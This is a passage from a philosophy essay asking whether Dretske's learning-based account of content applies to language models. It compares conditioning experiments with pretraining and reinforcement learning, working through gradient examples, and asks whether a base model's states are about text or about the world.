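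A better reason for treating the two kinds of learning differently comes from a 1969 experiment by David and Harriet Williams. They lit a key in front of hungry pigeons for a few seconds and then gave them food. If a pigeon pecked the key, the light went out and no food came. Most of the pigeons kept pecking on many trials anyway. A rat would stop pressing a lever if pressing it cancelled its food.

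The pigeons were not pecking to get food, so the consequences of an output matter to whether an animal acts for a result. Those consequences seem to matter much less to whether a state inside the animal is about the lit key. That state came to control pecking because the lit key was paired with food, and if a reflection later triggered it, we could call this an error for the same reason as in the rat.

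Stich gives an example in which an animal probably learns by both classical and operant conditioning. Fido's owner, Clyde, sometimes comes home drunk and beats him. Clyde fumbles with the lock when he is drunk, so Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The sound goes with many things, and Stich uses the case to ask which of them Fido's state represents. But suppose that at first the sound only made Fido tremble, because it predicted a beating whatever he did. If content required operant conditioning, his state would have had no content until he discovered that hiding worked. Yet the state would have indicated the same things before and after that discovery, and what it indicated would already have explained why it made him tremble.

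Receptivity to reward seems to belong to Dretske's account of the rat's desire, not to what makes C about the light. Pavlov's dog must respond to meat in some way, or the meat would not change it. But on Ludwig's account of Dretske, a pure desire for R is a tendency to form links when M *results* in R, and salivating doesn't result in meat. The slug's tail shock isn't a reward at all. Both animals need some event to change them, but they need not want that event or bring it about.

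### Learning without reward

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the maze before their behaviour showed it.

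During the first ten days, the rats got no food for correct turns, and whatever they learned had little effect on which way they turned. A single meal at the end of the maze on the eleventh day can hardly have taught them the right turn at fourteen separate points, so they must have used what they had already learned. If a state gets content only when reward gives it control over movement, the states that kept track of the maze had no content until the eleventh day. It is more natural to say that those states were about the maze before the rats were rewarded.

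The experiment does not settle the matter, because the experimenters took the rats out of the maze at the end of each run, and being taken out may have been a mild reward. Even the rats that never found food improved slightly.

W. J. Brogden's 1939 experiment with dogs avoids most of this difficulty. He presented a bell and a light together about two hundred times, without food or shock. He then used shocks to train each dog to lift a paw at one of the two. When he presented the other by itself, the dogs often lifted the paw, although it had never accompanied a shock. In the first stage the dogs had nothing to do or gain. They seem to have formed a link between two internal states, and the link affected their movements only later.

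Dretske's definition requires control over output, so on a literal reading the first stage gave these states no content. A defender of his general approach could count an internal state as an output if it can affect what the animal does. Content would still be connected to behaviour, but less directly. It would also be more common, because brains link many things that occur together and never use most of the links. The defender could justify this extension by saying that brains keep these links because such information is often useful, which gives the states a function before any particular movement depends on them.

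### The learning period in Dretske's earlier theory

Dretske's 1981 theory was not based on reward. In his 1983 summary, he describes teaching a child what a bird is. Adults show the child birds and other things, with "some kind of appropriate feedback", until the child can tell them apart. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the aeroplane has set off an internal state that the child developed for birds during this learning period.

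Dretske does not specify what kind of feedback the child gets. A parent could wait for the child to name each animal and then smile or frown, which is evaluative feedback. Or the parent could point to each animal and name it first, which is instructive feedback. The child could end up with the same concept either way, and the theory does not favour either kind of feedback. Dretske said he did not know how children manage it, and called it a miracle.

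The theory does require the child to learn to ignore some information. The sight of a particular bird carries information about its colour, size and surroundings, as well as the fact that it is a bird. The child has learned the concept when she can extract that last piece of information from many different sights and give it a single internal form, which then produces a consistent response. Dretske compared this to a program that recognises the letter A. The program recognises the letter, rather than merely passing on its input, because it discards information about size and orientation, forms the same internal state for every A, and produces a label.

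The same passage gives a way to decide what a state is about without relying on success or reward. Everything a teacher shows a child as an example of water also contains oxygen atoms, so every approved response to water is also an approved response to oxygen. Dretske proposes testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child doesn't respond to them, the presence of oxygen does not cause the child's response to water. The child's successes in training could not have shown this, because water and oxygen always appeared together.

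In 1984 the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the learning period cannot fix a state's content in the way Dretske proposed. If an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, it would have set off the same state in the child. So even during the lessons, the state may have carried only the information that something was a bird *or* an aeroplane, and calling the plane a bird afterwards would not be an error. The objection is serious, but reward would not remove it, because the state of the bird that avoids monarchs may likewise carry only the information that something is a monarch or a viceroy.

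The 1981 theory was in some respects even more permissive. Dretske allowed for concepts already formed at birth, whereas in 1988 he denied that the moth's inherited states were beliefs. In 1981 he also contrasted his view with theories on which a state's content depends largely on the output it produces. By 1988 he had given output a larger part, because he wanted content to explain behaviour. The move from the child to the rat therefore reflects a change in what he was trying to explain, and is only weak evidence that he had found reward necessary for content.

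### Doubts about function

Some critics doubt that conditioning can supply the functions Dretske needed. Stich complained that Dretske relied on an intuitive grasp of function without analysing it. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle agreed that he left the notion undefined, and argued that the notion he implicitly used does not fit the data from operant conditioning.

In an experiment published in 1948, Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight pigeons developed odd habits, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each pigeon had happened to be making its movement when food arrived. If so, reinforcement preserved the habits although they had never produced any food, and turning in circles had no effect that could count as its function. Later researchers disputed Skinner's explanation,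 because many of the movements turned out to be ones that pigeons tend to make when they expect food. On either explanation, the pigeons' learning did not depend on what their movements caused.

Hardcastle did not think the problem was fatal and suggested basing function on the changes that learning makes in the brain. She concluded that explaining behaviour requires knowing only which condition in the world goes with a circuit's activity and which movement that condition triggers. In her account, an animal's goals sometimes help to pick out the relevant condition. This preserves the link from indicator to output and gives reward a smaller role. It may also make error harder to explain, because a function was supposed to remain in place even when the current pairing of condition and activity failed.

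Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1992 that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought that parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory. One source of trouble is that a state can be very useful to an animal while being a poor indicator. Suppose a rat hears a click, and one click in twenty is the start of a severe shock, which the rat can avoid by leaving its feeder. Leaving costs it one pellet of food, and the shock is as bad as losing a hundred. On average, staying costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 pellets and leaving costs 1. In general, if p is the probability of a shock, L the loss it causes and c the cost of leaving, it pays to leave whenever

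pL > c.

In this case the rat benefits from leaving as long as p is above 0.01. Learning could therefore connect the rat's state to leaving even though only 5 per cent of the clicks are followed by a shock. On Dretske's strict standard the state does not indicate a shock, so it cannot acquire the function of indicating one. It does indicate the click, but the rat benefits from leaving only because of the shocks.

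The difficulty is greater for learning from reward than for learning to predict. How strongly the rat's state controls whether it leaves depends on how harmful a shock is as well as how probable, whereas a system that only learned to predict shocks would settle on a probability of 0.05 however harmful they were. Dropping the reward condition does not answer Godfrey-Smith's objection, since 0.05 is still far below 1, but it would at least make the strength of the connection depend only on the correlation.

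### Beliefs without a fixed behaviour

Ludwig's objection from the plasticity of behaviour is that a belief, such as the belief that someone has insulted you, has no single output for learning to connect it to. If a state C acquired its content when learning made it cause a movement M, that content cannot explain why C now causes a different movement. Saying that learning recruits C to cause any of several movements does not help, because the list of possible movements has no end. If we defined the output as whatever a belief with this content causes, we would have to know the content before we could say what learning had recruited C to do.

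Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could instead recruit C for a flexible role, in which C's effect would depend on the system's other states. Reinforcement strengthens whatever connection was active when a reward arrived. The reward affects the animal only through its senses, and its effect is the same no matter which distant condition C indicates. So it is hard to see how reinforcement could fit C for a role that depends on that condition and on the contents of all the animal's other beliefs.

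Part of this objection is weaker for artificial networks, whose states usually feed many outputs and whose effects can depend on one another. Suppose that a state C, with activity a, indicates that the subject of a sentence is plural, and a state B, with activity b, indicates that the sentence is in the past tense. Let the two together add wab to the score of the word "were", where w is a weight. If the network gives "were" a probability of p and "were" does come next, a step of gradient descent changes w by

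Δw = ηab(1 − p),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, a = b = 1 and p = 0.1, the weight grows by 0.09. If B is inactive, b is 0 and this weight doesn't change. Training can therefore teach the network to use C to favour "were" when B is active, and other weights can meanwhile teach it to use C to favour "are" in the present tense and "they" in a later sentence. Many language models contain multiplications of this general kind. C has no fixed output, but what it indicates explains each of its effects.

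A role with many parts also narrows down what C could be about, because the more outputs the training adjusts, the fewer conditions will explain all of C's effects. If C influenced only one word, it might indicate either a plural subject or a noun ending in "s". A state that indicated the ending would be less useful after "the children" and would wrongly favour "are" after "the bus". More than one candidate may remain, since two conditions that always occur together in the training data would explain the effects equally well.

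Ludwig's point about distant conditions is harder to answer. Dretske could reply that the learning process need not detect the distant condition, as long as C's correlation with it explains why changes involving C succeeded. That seems right for the rat, where food arrives only if the light is on. But networks and people also meet combinations of states that never occurred while they were learning. Their past then explains a particular output only if what they learned extends systematically to the new case, which depends on the individual system. So for networks, the objection no longer shows that a state can't be recruited for a flexible role, but a defender must still show that a particular state has acquired one.

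### A strict and a permissive reading

The learning requirement therefore has two main readings. On the permissive reading, a state C of a system has the content that F is the case if and only if:

- a change in that same system gave C control over an output, or over a further internal state that can affect its outputs; and
- the change happened because C indicated F.

On the strict reading, C has this content if and only if both of those conditions hold and, in addition:

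- the consequences of outputs that the system itself produced while in state C drove the change; and
- they did so because the system was receptive to them as a reward.

Both readings exclude the moth and the surgeon's rat. Pavlov's dog, the sea slug and the child whose parent simply names the birds all meet the permissive conditions but not the strict ones. Brogden's dogs meet the permissive conditions only because the first condition allows C to control another internal state. If it required C to control movement, the dogs' states would have had no content until the shocks began.

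Dretske's 1988 wording supports the permissive reading, except for this extension to internal states. He defines belief in terms of what a state indicates and its control over output, without mentioning consequences. The strict reading is closer to his rat example and his later remark about the scarlet gilia. But that remark was about whether the plant acts for a purpose, and the pigeons that went on pecking suggest that an animal's states can have content even when it isn't acting for a purpose. The permissive reading is therefore the better account of content, though the strict reading has a stronger claim as an account of acting for a purpose.

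## Whether prediction error is a form of reinforcement

On the strict reading of Dretske, a state gets its content from the consequences of what the system does, so pretraining could supply content only if prediction error works as reinforcement. There is some reason to think it does. Reinforcement makes an output more probable in the same circumstances, and training on prediction error makes the right token more probable in the same context. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are also more alike mathematically than one would expect from their names.

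### A single token

Suppose that a network has only three tokens to choose from. It gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the text continues with the third. Let y* be the token that actually comes next and p(y*) the probability the network gives it, here 0.1. Pretraining changes the parameters so as to raise log p(y*). The step on the three logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, is proportional to

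(0, 0, 1) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9).

Now suppose that the network draws one token at random from its own probabilities, and the training program pays a reward of 1 if the token is y* and 0 if it isn't. The average reward is p(y*), so training on reward raises p(y*) itself and not its logarithm. The two gradients are related by

∇p(y*) = p(y*) ∇log p(y*).

Since p(y*) is 0.1, the average step is a tenth of the pretraining step, or (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09). For this one example, the two signals push the network in the same direction and differ only in size.

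Each individual draw produces a step that differs from that average. In the simplest algorithm, each step is the gradient of the drawn token's log-probability multiplied by the reward. Nine times in ten, the network draws a wrong token, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. One time in ten, it draws the third token, and the step is (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), the same as in pretraining.

Most practical algorithms subtract the average reward first, so wrong draws have an effect too. If the network draws the first token, its reward is 0.1 below average and the logits change in proportion to (−0.03, +0.02, +0.01). This rightly lowers the first token, but it raises the second, which is also wrong, twice as much as the third, which is correct. The errors cancel out over many draws, and the average step is the same as before. But a single failure doesn't show which of the other tokens was right.

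The difference in size matters when a network learns from many examples. Pretraining pushes the right token's logit up by 1 − p, while reward pushes it up by p(1 − p) on average. When p is 0.9, the two pushes are nearly equal, at 0.1 and 0.09. When p is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.0099. Pretraining therefore changes the network most where the text was most surprising, while reward barely changes it where success is rare. If the right output had a probability of one in a million, it would take about a million samples to get the first reward.

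### Rewriting prediction as reward

In theory, a different reward closes the gap in size. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat each token as a complete episode of reinforcement learning. They reproduce the pretraining gradient with a reward of 1/p(y*) for drawing the right token, where p(y*) is the probability the network gives that token, and 0 for drawing any other. The program treats the reward as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. In the example, drawing the third token would earn 10 instead of 1. The network draws it a tenth of the time, so the average step is 0.1 × 10 × (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), which is the pretraining step.

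Wu and colleagues applied this by varying the reward. Some versions gave a larger reward for the right token, for example, and others penalised very unlikely wrong ones. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, they found that versions that concentrated probability on fewer tokens prepared a model better for later reinforcement learning than versions that spread it out.

The identity is exact, but it does not show that pretraining is reinforcement. It describes the average result of draws that never take place, because in pretraining the program computes the step directly from the text. The imagined reward is also odd, because it is larger for rarer responses. Under the same scheme, a rat would get ten pellets for a response it makes a tenth of the time and hardly more than one for a settled habit. Rothschild warns that almost any learning problem can be given some evaluative signal, so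 the fact that one kind of learning can be recast as another tells us little. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, agree that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement task by using the loss to define a reward. They add that it is unclear why anyone would want to, since the new task is harder, and that the reverse is not possible in general.

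Nor is the logarithm peculiar to pretraining. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where p is the probability that one attempt at a problem succeeds and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the first term. The slopes of the terms are 1, (1 − p), (1 − p)² and so on, and they add up to 1/p. When p is 0.1, that is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, of which ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the 1. This is where the factor of ten in the three-token example comes from. The method uses extra attempts to include more of the terms. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the factor 1/p then gives more weight to problems on which success is rare. The network still has to produce answers and have them scored, so a system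 can learn by reinforcement and maximise log p at the same time.

### Text that can continue in two ways

So far the text has had one right continuation. Suppose instead that the words "in the morning she drinks" occur many times in the training data, followed by "tea" 60 per cent of the time and by "coffee" 40 per cent of the time. Let p now be the probability the network gives to "tea", and 1 − p the probability it gives to "coffee".

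In pretraining, the average push on the logit of "tea" is 0.6 − p, where p is the probability the network gives "tea". The push is zero when p is 0.6, so the network's prediction settles at 60/40. The average loss there is about 0.67, compared with about 1.85 if p were 0.99. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that maximising the average log-probability of the next token is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy between the data's distribution and the network's.

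If the program pays 1 for each correct draw, the average reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

The average reward rises with p, the probability of drawing "tea", all the way to p = 1. A network that stays at 60/40 gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always draws "tea" gets 0.60. The average gradient on the logit of "tea" is 0.2p(1 − p), which is still positive at 60/40, so training continues until nearly all the probability is on "tea". In practice, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model would stop this earlier. With a penalty weight of 0.2, for example, a network that began at 60/40 would settle near 80/20.

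Prediction error and reward can therefore leave a network with different information. After pretraining, its probabilities distinguish a context in which "tea" follows 60 per cent of the time from one in which it follows 90 per cent. Training on reward alone would push the probability of "tea" towards 1 in both contexts. Barto and Dietterich draw a similar contrast between supervised learning, where the goal is to get the outputs right across a whole distribution of inputs, and reinforcement learning, where the goal is to find the single choice with the highest reward.

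However, we can't tell which kind of learning took place from where the probabilities settle. People who repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on often match their guesses to the frequencies, even though they would be right more often if they always chose the more likely light. A network that actually sampled tokens and received Wu and colleagues' reward of 1/p would also settle at 60/40.

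### Correction without a response

Barto and Dietterich take the term "reinforcement" from animal psychology, where a reinforcing event must stand in the proper relation to a response. Applying the term to pretraining requires a response, and nothing in pretraining is a good candidate.

Training corrects the network's output instead of reinforcing it. The network produced the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with 0.1 for the token y*, which the text supplied. Training raises the probability of y*, and so makes the network less likely to produce the same set of probabilities in the same context. It does strengthen the connection between an internal state and the logit of y*, but nearly every kind of learning strengthens some connection, and a connection is not something the system does.

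Barto and Dietterich illustrate the contrast between evaluative and instructive feedback with a person looking for a good phone signal. Each reading of the signal indicator shows how good the present spot is, but not where a better one is or even which way to walk. The person has to move around and try worse places to find the best one. In the supervised version, someone would tell the person where reception is best. Barto wrote in 1995 that evaluative feedback lacks the directional information in a supervised error signal. He also noted that evaluative feedback need not involve pleasure or pain, so even if a network has no feelings, that is not what stops pretraining from being reinforcement.

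The training signal is instructive even though the loss is a score. In the three-token example the loss is about 2.3, which measures how badly the network did but doesn't identify the right token. If the training program had only that number, it would have to try out changes and keep the ones that lowered the score, as evolution strategies do. But backpropagation begins with (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), and calculating those numbers requires knowing which token was correct. Calling this signal instructive is compatible with Rothschild's broader use of "evaluative feedback."

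Another difference is that a network's outputs during pretraining do not affect its next input. This matters a great deal for instrumental value, the worth of an output as a means to later success, but it does not separate prediction from reinforcement. In the one-token reward scheme, the program could also continue with the original text whatever token the network drew, and the reward would still reinforce the draw. Reinforcement requires only that something driving the learning depend on what the system did. The reward in that scheme depends on the token drawn, whereas the next token in pretraining is the same whatever the network outputs.

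The prediction error does depend on the network's output, since a better prediction produces a smaller loss. But the same is true of Pavlov's dog, at least on theories in which the dog learns from the difference between the meat it expected and the meat it got. The dog's expectations affect the size of that difference even though the dog has no effect on whether the meat arrives, and psychologists still count its learning as classical conditioning.

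Barto and Dietterich's example of a self-driving car shows what a learner misses when its outputs have no consequences. Engineers could train a program to copy an expert driver's steering from recordings. The expert never lets the wheels leave the road, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back. A small mistake can then put the program in a situation it has never met, and it may crash even if it steered correctly in 99.99 per cent of the recorded situations. A program that learned by driving would make such mistakes in training and learn to avoid them. Pretraining is like learning from the recordings, because the next input continues from the real text even after a wrong prediction. The model's own odd choices become part of its input only later, when it generates text.

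### Prediction as classical conditioning

Even if pretraining does not reinforce anything, it resembles classical conditioning, the other main kind of conditioning. Rothschild thinks that training a deep network to classify through backpropagation corresponds closely to classical conditioning, and he counts next-token prediction as supervised learning of this sort. Pavlov's dog learns to go from representing the bell to representing the food that reliably follows, much as the network learns to go from a stretch of text to a probability for the next token.

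The likeness extends to the learning rule. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that when a stimulus occurs, the strength V of its association with an outcome changes by

ΔV = k(λ − V_total),

where k is a learning rate, λ is the strength of association that the outcome can support (zero if it doesn't occur), and V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. In pretraining, the push on a token's logit is 1 − p if the token comes next and 0 − p if it doesn't. Both rules subtract what the system predicted from what happened. Rothschild quotes Rescorla's own remark that the error-correction rule used in neural networks is "virtually identical" to the one he and Wagner proposed.

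The rule explains a result Leon Kamin published in the late 1960s. Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. The rats learned little fear of the light. The noise already predicted the shock, so V_total was close to λ and there was almost no error left to learn from. The same thing can happen in a language model. If one internal state already gives "are" the right probability after plural subjects, a second state that indicates plural subjects equally well will gain no control over "are", so in Dretske's terms, training has not recruited it.

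Pavlov's dog and a language model in pretraining both learn which events follow which by reducing the error in their predictions, and the events don't depend on what either of them does. But meat made the dog salivate before any training, whereas an untrained network has no ready-made response to the token it learns to predict. Rothschild also stresses that a language model's architecture goes well beyond anything the conditioning theorists had in mind, and that a trained network's handling of new text may look much more like reasoning than like conditioning.

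### Prediction inside reinforcement learning

Rothschild goes further and argues that reinforcement learning itself often runs on supervised learning. A chess program receives the result only at the end of a long game, and the result does not show which moves were good. In temporal-difference learning, the program therefore learns to predict the result from each position. If it estimates the chance of winning at 0.50, makes a move, and then estimates it at 0.60, it adjusts the earlier estimate towards the later one, perhaps to 0.51. The later estimate serves as the correct answer, as a label does in supervised learning. The program can then choose moves that lead to positions with high estimates. Rothschild points to evidence that dopamine signals in the mammalian brain follow a similar error in the prediction of reward.

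Barto and Dietterich had already considered this view of temporal-difference methods and stopped short of calling them true supervised learning. The program computes the values from its own later estimates instead of getting them from a teacher, and the positions it learns from depend on the moves it chooses. They also describe methods that learn how to act directly, without estimating values. Some of the reinforcement learning used on language models is of this kind. It compares the reward for each of several replies to the same request with their average reward, without training a network to predict that average. So Rothschild is right about many reinforcement learning systems, but not all.

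His examples also show that the phrase "prediction error" is ambiguous. When the chess program's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60, things are going better than expected, and the change can strengthen the move that led to it. A fall in the estimate can weaken the move. An error in predicting reward can therefore reinforce behaviour. But an error in predicting a token isn't good or bad in this way. If the network predicts "tea" and the text continues with "coffee", the outcome differs from the prediction but is neither better nor worse. So the fact that errors in predicting reward reinforce behaviour in animals is no evidence that errors in predicting tokens do so in pretraining.

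### Whether supervised learning occurs in nature

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction is "very short-horizon RL", because the network makes a guess and the text turns out to differ from it. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, replied that this is learning from training data, not from experience. He thinks animals don't learn the way language models do, and said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature".

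Patel's suggestion runs into the difficulty about responses, since the network in pretraining assigns probabilities to all the tokens rather than choosing one. Sutton's view is harder to assess because he accepts that animals have two basic kinds of learning, one for prediction and one for control by trial and error, but denies that nature gives them examples of the right thing to do. His complaint therefore applies to pretraining only if the next token is an example of what the model should say. He thinks it is, and regards the token as an action for the model to copy rather than the world's response to the model.

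This is right about how people use the finished model. When a language model writes a reply, it draws tokens from its probabilities, and each one becomes part of the reply. During pretraining, however, the next token is the next event in a document. As Sutton said, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He meant this as a reason to deny that predicting tokens is a goal, but it also describes the situation of Pavlov's dog. On this description, pretraining belongs with the prediction learning that he accepts in animals.

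Rothschild concedes that Sutton is probably right about supervised learning in its most direct form, because animals don't receive sets of labelled examples. But he suggests that nature provides something close to it, since each moment of experience can serve as the label for a prediction made the moment before. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the brain learns this way, though the theory is controversial. Whether animals do learn this way matters little to Dretske's question, because a child can acquire a concept from a parent who names each bird, even if no wild animal learns from a teacher.

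### Rewards for predicting existing text

Pretraining usually combines existing text with instructive feedback. Researchers have recently separated the two by training models on existing text with rewards. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) took solutions to 4,428 competition mathematics problems and chose points in them where the next token was hard to predict. At each point the model wrote eight separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a definite prediction. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the beginning of the real continuation and 0 if it didn't. Training then made the successful reasoning more probable.

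After this training, the model predicted 23.75 per cent of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.43 per cent when the starting model predicted them directly. The starting model got only 1.41 per cent right when it reasoned first. Much of what it learned was therefore how to use reasoning for this unfamiliar task. Dong and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to reason from another model's output, rather than a base model, and trained it further only on mathematics. The experiment does not show that a network could learn language from rewards alone. Such learning would probably be extremely slow, because a network that rarely predicts correctly is rarely rewarded.

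*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) moves further from instruction. The model reasons about the next phrase or sentence in ordinary web text, and a second model scores how closely its prediction matches the real one in meaning. The researchers found that comparing the prediction directly with the next segment was too strict, because a prediction could run on into later segments. Since the score depends on meaning, many outputs besides the original wording can earn a reward.

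Hatamizadeh and colleagues criticise the all-or-nothing reward in Dong and colleagues' method, and replace it with one based on prediction error. Their model writes a short thought before each chosen token. The reward is

log p(next token | text and thought) − log p(next token | text alone),

where a slowly updated copy of the network, which sees no thought, supplies the second term. If the copy gives the next token a probability of 0.10 and the thought raises it to 0.50, the thought earns about 1.6. If the thought lowers it to 0.05, the reward is about −0.7. On average the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy that the thought brings about. On a set of mathematics and science tests, this training raised a small base model's average from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9.

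In this method, a fall in prediction error is a reinforcement. When the network produces a thought that makes the next token easier to predict, this consequence makes similar thoughts more probable. The program treats the reward as a fixed number and changes the network only through the tokens of the thought, so unlike in pretraining, the correct token never raises its own logit. Log p of the next token is a reinforcement when it is used to score something the network has done, but an instruction when the program differentiates it directly.

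A model can also learn from consequences through a prediction loss. Developers sometimes have a model attempt a problem many times, discard the failures, and train it to predict its own successful attempts with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The feedback at the last step is instructive, but the consequences of the model's outputs determined what it learned from. *RL2ML* (2026) explains mathematically why this works. Averaging the gradients of the successful attempts alone estimates the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of success. In the three-token example, each successful draw contributes (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), which is the same as the pretraining step. If developers used the same attempts to train a *different* model, that model would learn only from instruction, because the successes were not its own. To tell whether a system has learned from consequences, one therefore has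 to know who produced the training text and why it was included, as well as the loss function.

### The two readings of the learning requirement

On the permissive reading, this comparison doesn't count against pretraining. Prediction error gives a state control over an output because of what the state indicates, even though prediction error is not a reinforcement. The same happens in classical conditioning and in the image classifier that Butlin discusses.

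Pretraining does not count as reinforcement on the strict reading, because the network produces no token that could have consequences, and the next token is the same whatever the network predicts. Counting the probabilities as outputs and a lower loss as their reward would also make Pavlov's dog qualify, since its expectations become less mistaken with training too, and the strict reading was meant to exclude such cases. The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Hatamizadeh and colleagues do satisfy the strict reading, if being receptive to reward means only being changed by it. Even then, only the states whose influence the rewards changed would gain content from them.

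The three-token example makes it hard to accept the strict reading as an account of content. Two identical networks read the same words and enter the same internal state C. One draws the third token and receives a reward of 1. The other draws nothing, and the program supplies the third token from the text. With the simplest algorithm and the same step size, each weight changes by the same amount in both networks, and in both the change is due to the token paired with C. On the strict reading, this step helps to give C a content in the first network but not in the second. The difference in history may well matter to whether the first network was trying to do something, but it is much less clear why it should matter to what C is about.

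## Whether pretraining gives content about text or about the world

If the permissive reading of Dretske is right, pretraining can give a network's states content, but it is still an open question what that content is. The state C that raises the score of "are" indicates a plural subject, which is a feature of a sentence. If all of a base model's states indicated only features of text, the model could have states about nouns, spellings and the words that usually appear near "coconut", but none about coconuts. Text is part of the world, so the disagreement is over whether any of the content extends beyond text to the things people write about.

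### The argument that the content is only about text

Sceptics argue roughly as follows.

1. What a state has the function of indicating depends on what the feedback responded to during training.
2. In pretraining, the feedback responds only to which tokens follow which.
3. So a base model's states have functions that concern only tokens.
4. So those states are about text and nothing else.

We can write the second step as an equation. Let T be the training text, W everything else about the world, and Δθ the change that training makes to the parameters. Then

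P(Δθ | T, W) = P(Δθ | T).

The world affects the training only through the text. If coconuts had been cube-shaped but people had still written exactly the same sentences, the network would have learned the same things.

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with a story. Two castaways on separate islands talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and begins answering one of the castaways. It has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if the castaway asked something practical, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this expectation in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), because language models often answer such questions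 plausibly. In their version, the worry remains even though the castaways may never notice the change.

Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that in 2021 Butlin doubted that a language model's output could be meaningful, because predicting words is a task about relations between words. Butlin held this view before the paper in which he set out Dretske's conditions, and Grindrod adds that he has since modified it.

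Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar view of the task by asking what counts as success. He follows Shea, for whom an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at any small dark thing that flies past because such things were usually nutritious. A frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has therefore failed. Pretraining establishes a habit of producing probable continuations. These are usually also semantically appropriate (they make sense and fit the facts), but where the two differ, training selects only for probability.

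Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". Williams thinks a base model's task is to predict what people write.

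Grindrod supports the sceptical argument by imagining a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A network could presumably learn to predict text in this language and write convincing new passages. Success in pretraining therefore doesn't require any connection between words and things, and Grindrod concludes that pretraining doesn't give a network functions that involve the world.

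The case shows that a network can learn to predict text that is about nothing, but not what happens when the text does depend on the world. An experimenter could train a rat by stimulating its optic nerve without any light, but we would not infer that the states of ordinary rats are never about lights. The patterns in the artificial language must also have a source, and if that source is a program with hidden settings, a network might learn to track those settings.

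In a stronger version of the case, the artificial text is, by sheer coincidence, identical to the English text used to train a real model. The two networks could then end up with the same weights, but on Dretske's account only the one trained on the real English text might have states about coconuts, just as a trained model differs from a random file that happens to match it.

Grindrod argues that the words language models produce can have meaning because the models draw on a language that people already use, much as someone can talk about Aristotle by relying on a name that others have passed down. That may be correct, but it concerns the sentences a model writes, and the states inside the model could still be about only patterns of words.

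### How the world affects the feedback

The sceptical argument is weakest at its first step, because what the feedback directly responds to may not fully explain why training kept a state.

Suppose the training text includes thousands of old diaries and harbour logs, and a state C becomes active when the dates in a passage fall close to a full moon. After the words "the night was", the token "bright" follows 40 per cent of the time when C is active, but the network so far gives it a probability of only 10 per cent. By the formula for a single weight, the average push on the connection from C to "bright" is proportional to 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the connection grows. The 0.40 is a fact about text, but it has an explanation outside the text. If the moon had given no light, the diarists would not have written "bright" more often on those dates, and the connection would not have grown. The moon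 also explains why the same state helps predict high tides in the logs of harbour masters who never saw the diaries.

The equation in the sceptical argument is true of this case, but the same kind of equation holds whenever one cause acts through another. For example, once we know which signals reached the rat's brain, whether the light in the cage was on makes no further difference to what the rat learned. We still say the rat learned to press because food came when the light was on.

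Teleosemantics requires that a state's content come from a function the state acquired through selection or learning. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in their 2024 paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models can meet this requirement. One reason to agree is that a part can have a different function from the whole. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave offspring, but the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how hearts helped. In the same way, training may select a whole network for predicting text while one of its states has the function of tracking the moon.

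Williams accepts that a model trained to predict text could have intermediate steps that are about the world. If a passage seems to come from someone who knows little geography, a base model might start with the real capitals and then adjust its answer towards the mistakes such a person would make. Its final output would succeed by being probable, but one of the steps would be about real capitals. Or the model might rely directly on which city names tend to accompany which country names. We can't tell which of these it does just from knowing its overall task.

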